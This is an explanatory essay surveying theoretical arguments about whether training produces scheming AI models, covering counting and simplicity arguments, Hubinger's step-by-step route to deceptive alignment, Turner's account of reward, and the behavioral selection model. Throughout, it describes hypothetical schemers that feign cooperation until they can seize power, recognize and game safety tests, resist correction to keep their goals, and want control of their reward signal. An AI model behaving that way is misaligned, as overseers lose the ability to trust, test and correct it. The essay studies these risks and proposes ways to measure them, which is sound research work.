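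Carlsmith also notes that the simplicity argument has strange implications. If the simplest long-term goal were maximizing hydrogen, we should expect a model to want hydrogen even if its training was all about gold coins. And if training keeps simplifying the model's goal, cooperating won't protect that goal, which removes a common motive for scheming. Hubinger answered, in a discussion that Carlsmith reports, that the model would cooperate because it might turn out to be the kind of model that training favours. Carlsmith replied that a model which can tell that its goal is not the simplest has no reason to think it is that kind. The usual story of scheming, in which a model wants to avoid being changed, makes sense if training steers one network, but the simplicity argument predicts schemers by leaving those changes out.

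### The objection from overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to ordinary generalization. A network that generalizes has to compute fairly specific functions, while one that only memorizes its training examples can do almost anything on new inputs. There are more functions that only memorize, so by this reasoning we should expect SGD to find one of those.

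They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions get even half of the remaining sums right. Yet the trained network generalized, so SGD is nothing like a random draw from them. Counting every function equally fails here for the same reason as in the network with seven binary inputs.

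Critics of these arguments blame their reliance on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Equal probabilities for the six faces of a die are accurate, but equal probabilities for every orientation in space would imply that the die often lands balanced on an edge or a corner. Similarly, if we divide models into schemers and non-schemers, the rule gives a probability of one half that a model is a schemer, and if we list every possible goal, it gives a probability close to one.

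One could reply that indifference is valid for whatever is most fundamental, and that a model's goal is more fundamental than its behaviour because the goal causes the behaviour. Belrose and Pope reject this picture of goals. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many surgical plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might pick one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Although the system contains an explicit objective, they don't expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital. They see a goal as a way of describing a pattern of behaviour, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

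The overfitting example refutes the strict argument if we count functions equally, but it is weaker evidence about schemers. A network that only memorizes fails on new examples of the same kind, whereas a schemer would do well on them because it still has a reason to cooperate. So deep learning's success on such tests doesn't show that training avoids schemers. A model that behaves well until it can safely seize power would be dangerous under either view of what goals are, so we don't need to settle that question.

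### The replies

In a comment on the essay, Hubinger replied that one should count the programs that could produce the behaviour, not the functions. In this count, a program is an endless string of random bits, and the machine may ignore everything after a certain point, so a program that needs 100 specific bits has probability 2^(−100). Suppose that a general rule for addition takes 100 bits, and that a program which memorizes the examples takes 200 bits plus m more that determine its answers to new problems. The 2^m versions of the memorizing program each have probability 2^(−200−m), so their total probability is 2^(−200) whatever m is. The general rule is therefore more probable than all the memorizing programs combined, and the parody fails.

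The same calculation can favour schemers. Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify the simplest aligned goal, 20 bits to specify that a goal is long-term, and 15 more to specify which long-term goal it is. The aligned goal is then 32 times as likely as any particular schemer's goal. But there are 2^15 such goals, with a total probability of 2^(−20), so a schemer of some kind is 1,024 times as likely as the aligned model. If the aligned goal took only 15 bits, it would be 32 times as likely as all the schemers together. The reply is mathematically valid, but the result depends on bit counts that nobody knows.

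One of the essay's two writers objected that this prior strongly favours short programs, so it is not indifferent, and that there is no reason to expect conclusions about idealized machines to hold for neural networks. Hubinger granted that the biases of real networks are not purely about simplicity but considered the prior a reasonable first approximation. Valle Pérez and colleagues' results give it some support, since random networks produced simple functions far more often. But their study measured the simplicity of a list of 128 outputs, which doesn't show whether a network can represent a long-term goal more simply than an aligned one.

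Hubinger also cited his *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which training removed deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Another commenter pointed out that the researchers had deliberately put the behaviour there. The result is evidence that training may not remove scheming once it exists, but it doesn't show that training would produce it.

Carlsmith replied that he relies mainly on the hazy argument. If we know only that Bob's town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food, even if we learn that he recently went golfing in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses. Carlsmith thinks it would likewise have been reasonable to worry about overfitting before seeing the evidence, and that being wrong about overfitting doesn't make the worry about schemers unreasonable.

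This defence works only while we know little about what training favours. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence of a bias against schemers would quickly outweigh the count, and Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of this kind. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which may have trouble with long chains of reasoning. They also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little under small changes to the input, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. But fine-tuned language models can behave very differently depending on a few words in the prompt, as the inoculation-prompt experiments show. So the evidence lowers the probability of schemers by an amount that is hard to estimate, and the hazy argument doesn't give a precise probability to start from.

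### Measuring the volume of schemers

Researchers could study the dispute empirically if they could measure how much of parameter space schemers occupy. Scherlis and Belrose's method comes closest to doing this, so Belrose helped develop a way to test the kind of claim she had criticized. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement.

Measuring the volume of schemers would first require a way to tell a schemer from a saint. The method compares networks by their answers, and schemers and saints answer training prompts alike, so the volume measured around a saint could include schemers. Researchers would have to add inputs that offer a convincing chance to gain power, and a capable schemer might recognize these as tests. They could instead train schemers deliberately and measure the volume around them, as with the poisoned image classifier. But a deliberately trained schemer might not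 resemble one that arises by itself, and the measurement would miss the many other regions that contain schemers.

The estimates would also have to be extremely precise. The exponent for Pythia 31M was 360 million, and a ratio of 2^100 between schemers and saints would change such an exponent by only about 30. To detect that ratio, each exponent would have to be accurate to about one part in 12 million, unless the errors in the two estimates cancelled. The relevant volume also depends on the starting distribution. If the goals form during fine-tuning, it is probably the volume around the pretrained model. Researchers could sample there directly, but Gröger and colleagues' results suggest that random changes might almost never produce a schemer even if training could.

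Even an exact volume would not show how likely training is to produce a scheming model, because training doesn't always follow volume. The set of starting points from which training leads to scheming, the kind of measure that Scherlis and Belrose proposed as a next step, would be a better guide. But researchers would have to run the training many times to find it, so the selection argument would depend on observations of the path training takes.

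### The evolution analogy

Evolution is an actual case to compare with these counts. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but people want food, company and status, and many use contraception. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* notes, for example, that ancestral selection made people care a great deal about getting enough nutrition. An optimization process can therefore produce agents that pursue something other than what it optimizes for, and a trained system need not pursue low loss.

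Carlsmith uses the analogy with evolution to ask which kind of model we should expect. He imagines evolution acting on humans for vastly longer while technology stays as it is. The winners might value genetic fitness itself, or something close to it, such as having many children. Or they might have long-term plans of their own and spread their genes as a means to power, like schemers. He warns that the comparison is loose. Evolution selects genomes, which build brains that then learn values, and culture also shapes people. Human evolution also has no clear equivalent of an AI system's chance to escape.

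A common objection is that evolution filters a population, while gradient descent edits one network. Whitelam and colleagues showed that mutating and testing a single network follows the gradient on average, so this difference matters less than it seems for the direction of small changes. It matters more for the argument that training would produce a schemer because schemers are numerous. A rare type can spread through a population by leaving more descendants, but the single network in a training run has to become a schemer through successive updates. Gradient descent also directly changes the weights that produce behaviour, whereas evolution changes genes, and much of the resulting behaviour depends on development and learning.

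The part that survives is that evolution and SGD both respond to what an organism or network does in the circumstances it meets, so two motives that lead to the same actions there get the same feedback, whether that feedback culls a population or adjusts one network. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of this problem, which asks whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. They answer that there is no precise inner goal to get right, and that evolution and SGD need only produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to encounter. Relying on this has a weakness, which is that circumstances can change after the motives have formed, as contraception shows.

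We can't infer from the analogy how often training produces such a mismatch, because human evolution is a single case. The analogy also gives little support to the simplicity argument, because human goals are related to survival and reproduction in ways we can understand, as Carlsmith points out, and don't look like the simplest goals that would have worked.

When an audience member asked Hubinger where humans belong among his three kinds of model, he pointed out that one can also compare a person's learned values with the brain's reward system. He saw some deception in that relationship, since people take antidepressants that alter the reward system that shaped them. This comparison avoids the objection about populations because learning changes a single brain. But Hubinger thought humans were a mixture of the three kinds, and he expected AI systems to be a mess too.

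### Arguments from 2025 and 2026

More recent work tends to treat the question as open until someone establishes what training favours. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that several goals can be consistent with the same training rewards and that inductive biases determine which one generalizes. It adds that one system may have harmless short-term goals in some contexts and unwanted long-term goals in others. Such a system fits neither category in a count that sorts whole models into schemers and non-schemers.

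In December 2025, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compared rival predictions that AI systems will seek reward, follow context-dependent habits or pursue arbitrary long-term goals. It traced them all to the same justification, that each motivation can produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. This keeps the selection step of Carlsmith's argument but makes clear that selection alone can't decide between the candidates. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection and deliberation could change its motives, and counting the models that fit the training data would leave this out too.

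*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers failed to state what more mundane explanations would predict. It accepts that there are good theoretical reasons to think scheming is possible, and treats them as reasons to measure how current systems behave. A model that schemes when a researcher tells it to shows only that it can scheme, and to show a propensity it would have to choose to scheme when nobody told it to or when its instructions forbade it.

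## Arguments about AI goals that follow the model through training

If training steers one network, the goals it ends up with depend on what the network was already doing when the feedback arrived. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known case for this view of reinforcement learning. Turner thinks of reward as a signal that strengthens the computations that led to it. He rejects the common assumptions that a trained agent will come to value reward itself and that a reward function specifies how good each outcome is.

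His example is eating pizza with friends. The taste is rewarding, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby. Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person mostly learns to go for pizza. Similarly, a robot rewarded for putting trash in a can was presumably attending to the trash, so training strengthens its trash-handling and gives it no particular interest in the button its trainer presses to deliver the reward.

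The policy gradient makes this precise for a simple robot that either reaches for the object in front of it or does nothing. Let its logit for reaching be a·s + b·q, where s is 1 if the object is trash and q is 1 if the robot predicts that reaching will bring reward. The logit for doing nothing is fixed at zero, and both weights start at zero. Each time the robot reaches for trash and earns a reward of 1, the update adds η(1 − p)·s to a and η(1 − p)·q to b, where η is the learning rate and p is the probability of reaching.

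If the robot makes no predictions about reward during training, q is zero and b never changes. By the time it reaches for trash 98% of the time, a is about 4 and b is still 0. A robot that predicted reward from the start would pick up trash just as often, but both its weights would be about 2. Suppose each robot then sees the reward button, with no trash in sight, and correctly predicts that pressing it brings reward. The robot with b = 0 has no preference about pressing it, while the other reaches for it 88% of the time.

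The argument depends on whether a model represents reward and uses that representation to choose actions while it is earning reward. Turner assumed in 2022 that early agents would not. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that he had not understood that pretraining on text would make thoughts about reward available from the start of reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback may well strengthen them. The inoculation-prompt experiments fit his general principle, since models rewarded for the same cheating generalized differently depending on how the instructions had described it.

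### Whether greedy updates change the risk

A reader replied in the comments that a capable model which chooses the actions it expects to be rewarded will usually outperform one that merely tries to complete the task, because real reward signals are imperfect. Gradient descent should therefore move towards the reward-seeking model over time. He agreed that gradient descent is greedy and local and won't find the best possible policy, but he didn't see which of its failures would change the conclusion about risk. He also thought the argument from existing computations would rule out abilities that training does produce, since a language model starts out with no grasp of what words mean and gains it in training. In the robot example, if b starts slightly above zero, the gradient also changes whatever weights compute q, so training can build the prediction of reward as well as strengthen it.

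Turner answered that predicting text differs from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns only from actions it takes. He imagined an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and now faces a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. If the agent understands its own training, it may stay out of the maze, because eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that pursues blueberries and collects fewer raspberries. By the formula for two actions, p(1 − p)Δ, the push towards the maze is about 25 when the agent enters it half the time and 0.0001 when it enters one time in a million. Another reader objected that an agent able to foresee this change could also foresee the larger reward and would seek it. Which of them is right about a given model depends on how often it tries the higher-reward behaviour, which researchers can count.

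Turner's account makes an AI system that cares only about its reward signal less likely, which some people find reassuring. But the raspberry agent avoids correction to keep its goal, much as a schemer would. Turner's essay also includes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI system would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. And if reward does not determine a model's goals, developers can't ensure good goals just by writing a better reward function. They also need to know which computations the rewards strengthened.

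### Hubinger's route to a schemer

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger also compares his three kinds of model under high path dependence. He asks how many changes training must make to reach each kind, and how much each change improves performance. He assumes thorough training examples, as he does for low path dependence.

An internally aligned model would have to perfect its goals before it learned that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely if the intended goal is complicated. Early on, a rough proxy such as heading for the right side of the screen scores nearly as well as the intended goal, and most of the improvement comes from understanding the world. Developers also spend far more computation on pretraining, which mainly teaches a model about the world, than on fine-tuning, which mainly corrects its goals. He makes an exception for simple objectives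 such as predicting text.

His route to a schemer has no such problem with order:

1. The model learns rough proxies for what the developers want, along with facts about the world.
2. Its knowledge improves faster than its proxies, so it comes to understand its training, and what the developers want, while its own goal is still wrong.
3. Gradient descent extends the goal in time, for example from gold coins in this episode to gold coins forever.
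4. The model works out that it will get more coins in the long run if it cooperates until it can safely stop. It now uses everything it knows about the developers' wishes, and its performance jumps.
5. The goal no longer affects what the model does in training, so training stops correcting it.

A corrigibly aligned model would instead use the same knowledge to replace its proxies with a pointer to its concept of what the developers want. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That is usually its mother, but a duckling raised by people follows them, and learning what a mother is doesn't change this, because its mother isn't what it cares about. Training would have to correct the pointer in case after case, whereas a schemer would act on each new fact about the developers' wishes as soon as it learned it.

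Step 5 is a claim about the gradient on the model's goal. If every long-term goal leads to the same actions in training, a small change in the goal doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero. Hubinger acknowledges that regularization could still alter the goal. The goal could also drift if the weights that encode it have other functions, because updates that adjust those functions would change the goal too. Researchers could test step 5 by giving a model a long-term goal, letting it learn that it is in training, and measuring how fast further training changes the goal compared with a model that doesn't know it is in training.

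When Hubinger gave the talk in 2022, he thought language models lacked the necessary situational awareness, which means knowing that they are models in training and how training can change them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, became more aware during its development that it was being evaluated.

### Goals that form before the model understands training

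Carlsmith distinguishes long-term goals that training creates because they lead to scheming, as in Hubinger's step 3, from long-term goals that arise for other reasons and lead to scheming later. In the second case, a model might learn to want gold coins over all time because nothing in its early training distinguished this from wanting them in the current episode. Once it understood its situation, it would see that cooperating protects the goal.

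He thinks such goals could arise naturally because goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve a mathematics problem in five minutes may still care afterwards whether someone solves it. Models may also measure time in steps or words, and a limit in those units may not match the end of the episode. But training doesn't reward caring about the future, and it penalizes any model that gives up present reward for it. If the model spends its five minutes asking other people to solve the problem within the next century, it gets no reward.

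Before the model becomes aware, developers can therefore offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more later and train it not to accept. After it becomes aware, a schemer could refuse the offer to look harmless, and developers would learn nothing from the test.

In the red-door model, the effect of such examples depends heavily on how common they are. Training on red doors alone, with weights starting from zero, gives weights of 0.5 for doors and 0.5 for redness. If a share f of the examples are then blue doors, which should also score 1, the weight on redness shrinks after a brief adjustment roughly as e^(−ft), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. If awareness develops after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a 1% share of blue doors reduces the weight to about 0.18 by then, while a 0.1% share reduces it only to about 0.45.

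Carlsmith doubts that developers could rely on correcting a model's goals before it becomes aware that it is being trained. They may not think of all the proxies they need to train against, and may not know when the model becomes aware. A model pretrained on text already knows a great deal about how AI training works, so the period before awareness could be very short. Goals can also change after this period, for instance if a model with many vague inclinations reflects on them and settles on a long-term aim. His argument depends on how long the period lasts and how quickly training corrects a wrong goal during it.

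### The nearest goal that earns full reward

Even if no long-term goal arises by itself, a model may become aware of its situation while its goal still earns less than the maximum reward. Gradient descent will then tend to make whatever small change improves the reward most. Carlsmith asks which fully rewarded goal is easiest to reach through such changes, and finds some reason to expect a schemer's. Such goals are common, so one is likely to be close to the model's current goal. Removing the time limit from that goal, or making it less tolerant of the risk of failure, might be enough.

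This argument combines steering with a count of possible goals. If ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants are scattered at random around Bob's house, there is a 91% chance that the nearest is Chinese. But the count matters much less if all the Chinese restaurants are in one district. Carlsmith notes that schemers' goals may be clustered in the same way, because a model that cares only about the current episode has to develop a longer time horizon to reach any of them.

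Earlier training has also pushed the model towards the intended goal. If it wants round gold things when the developers want gold coins, a small correction gives it the right goal, and this may be no harder than extending its existing goal from the current episode to all time. The intended goal has a larger advantage over scheming if the model is a tangle of habits and impulses. These would all be directed at the current episode, so turning the model into a schemer would mean redirecting most of them and perhaps building new machinery for planning. Carlsmith doesn't see why gradient descent would need a long series of corrections to reach an honest goal but could move directly to a schemer's goal, as Hubinger seems to suggest.

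More basically, he doubts whether small steps lead to scheming at all. Suppose scheming adds h·s to the reward, where h is how far ahead the model cares and s is its awareness, and thinking about the future subtracts 0.1h. The slope in h is then s − 0.1, so training shortens the horizon until awareness passes 0.1 and lengthens it afterwards. In this case Hubinger's step 3 works. But a model that cares about one extra hour has no reason to scheme if the developers can still modify it when the hour is over. If scheming adds to the reward only beyond some much longer horizon, the slope before that point is −0.1 however aware the model is, and training never lengthens the horizon that far.

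Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, since people also once found it hard to believe that small improvements could produce an eye. He describes a more gradual version in which one of a model's many drives is already long-term and leads to a little strategic cooperation, and reward then strengthens that drive, as Turner's account would predict. Researchers could look for a smooth path by taking a model with a short-term goal, training a copy to scheme, and measuring the reward of networks on a straight line between the two models' weights. A barrier on that line would be weak evidence against the route, because a curved path might avoid it.

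### Understanding the goal before having long-term aims

The order in which a model learns concepts and acquires goals can also support the opposite conclusion. To deceive its developers, a model must pursue some goal of its own, distinguish that goal from the intended one, care about the future beyond the episode, and know that it is in training. Pretraining teaches a language model what it means to follow instructions or act ethically while it has few, if any, goals. When fine-tuning starts to give it goals, it already has a concept of the intended one, so there may be no reason for it to develop a separate proxy.

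If the model's goal is its own flawed idea of what the developers want, it cannot deceive them about that goal, because it does not know the idea is wrong. Its mistakes lower its reward, so training improves the idea, and the goal with it. Hubinger's story requires examples on which a proxy does worse than the intended goal, since otherwise the model would gain nothing by pretending. Training on those same examples corrects the proxy as long as the model isn't yet a schemer. Developers are likely to train models on short tasks before long ones, which leaves time for this correction.

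*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that current systems need to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives, although a model can understand a concept without caring about it.

Hubinger could accept most of this. He too expects understanding to come before good goals, but he thinks it gives a model with a wrong goal a reason to feign good behaviour, whereas in this argument it supplies the right target for training. The disagreement is about whether a wrong goal is already in place by then, and how hard it is for training to attach the model's behaviour to a concept it has. Gröger and colleagues' results with one trained vector per layer suggest that this can be easy. But models also learn concepts of villains in pretraining, and training on insecure code seems to make them act like one.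 Early understanding therefore helps only if the training signal picks out the right concept.

Researchers could test the order directly with copies of a model saved throughout training. They could measure whether each copy recognizes the intended behaviour, whether it knows it is in training, and whether it will give up reward in the current episode for something later. But a model that knows it is in training might hide whether it would give up that reward.

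### Whether training favours planning

Schemers have to work out that cooperation serves their goals, so they need some ability to plan. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training favours networks containing a search for good actions, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes this, using "search" to mean selection in Demski's sense.

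A short program can take a very long time to run. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Human programmers like short programs because their time is valuable. A neural network is instead limited by a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov's example is 50 consecutive steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Computation used to evaluate candidates can't also be used to produce a better direct response, so he expects gradient descent to produce something closer to a large bundle of rules of thumb.

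If Vendrov is right, Hubinger's step 3 becomes harder, because there may be no separate goal that training can extend while the rest of the network adapts by itself. But Vendrov allows that training might favour networks that are controllers in Demski's sense, which could also pursue goals. He also expects search to develop where few shortcuts exist, as in random mazes. One commenter thought networks would learn efficient searches guided by rules of thumb. Another, John Wentworth, uses "search" for any general method of solving problems, and people solve problems this way while considering very few candidate solutions.

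The argument is also weaker for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each word they write is another run through the network, so the limit on a single run doesn't apply to the whole chain. Interpretability researchers could test Vendrov's claim by checking whether a network compares several options before acting, and whether this becomes more common as developers allow more computation. This would not show what purpose the options serve.

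### Selection among parts of one model

Some positions combine selection and steering. In the persona account of Marks and colleagues, fine-tuning selects a character and also refines it, which is a form of steering. Turner's principle can also apply here, because the computation that a reward strengthens may belong to a character the model is already playing.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris apply selection to the parts of a single network in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They define a cognitive pattern as a computation that influences a model's actions, such as a habit of grabbing nearby trash or a desire for reward. They suggest measuring a pattern's influence by removing it and seeing how much the probabilities of the model's actions change. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

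To predict which patterns will win, they draw a diagram of causes and effects. Suppose a coding model earns reward for each test its program passes, plus a score from another model that judges its work. A desire to write correct programs is not the best fit, because the model can earn more by also passing tests that are themselves wrong and by pleasing the judge. In the simplest version of the diagram, three kinds of motive fit best:

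| Motive | Why it earns full reward | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward or continued influence | It aims at what training strengthens, or at something very close | Probably keeps following whatever local incentives it meets |
| Scheming | It needs influence later to reach its long-term goal | Tries to gain power |
| A mixture of narrower motives | Together they cover every way of earning reward in training | Depends on the particular mixture |

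Mallen and Shlegeris compare the next step to Bayesian updating. Training favours patterns that fit, but the result also depends on a prior, which includes the effects of pretraining and any bias towards simple or fast computation. They don't expect the best-fitting motives to displace all others. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without some forms of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. The prior might even remove scheming. If a schemer never does anything in training except earn reward, the parts that distinguish it from a reward seeker may gradually disappear, which would contradict the stable endpoint in Hubinger's step 5.

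Developers also select models in a more literal sense when they test finished models and change the training if they dislike the results. For example, they might offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward seeker would accept and reveal itself, but a schemer would usually refuse because it wants to be deployed. These tests may therefore remove reward seekers but leave competent schemers.

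Mallen and Shlegeris accept that strong path dependence would make their model much less useful. A system that developers caught and penalized for one form of cheating early in training might never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. Their diagram would include that reward even though the system never received it. Researchers could test how common this is by restarting training from several early copies of a system, making some of them try the neglected behaviour, and checking whether the copies still differ at the end. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen expects that the motives of AI systems with better memory and more communication between copies will keep changing after deployment, much as culture changes people's motives, so even an accurate account of training might not predict what these systems eventually want.
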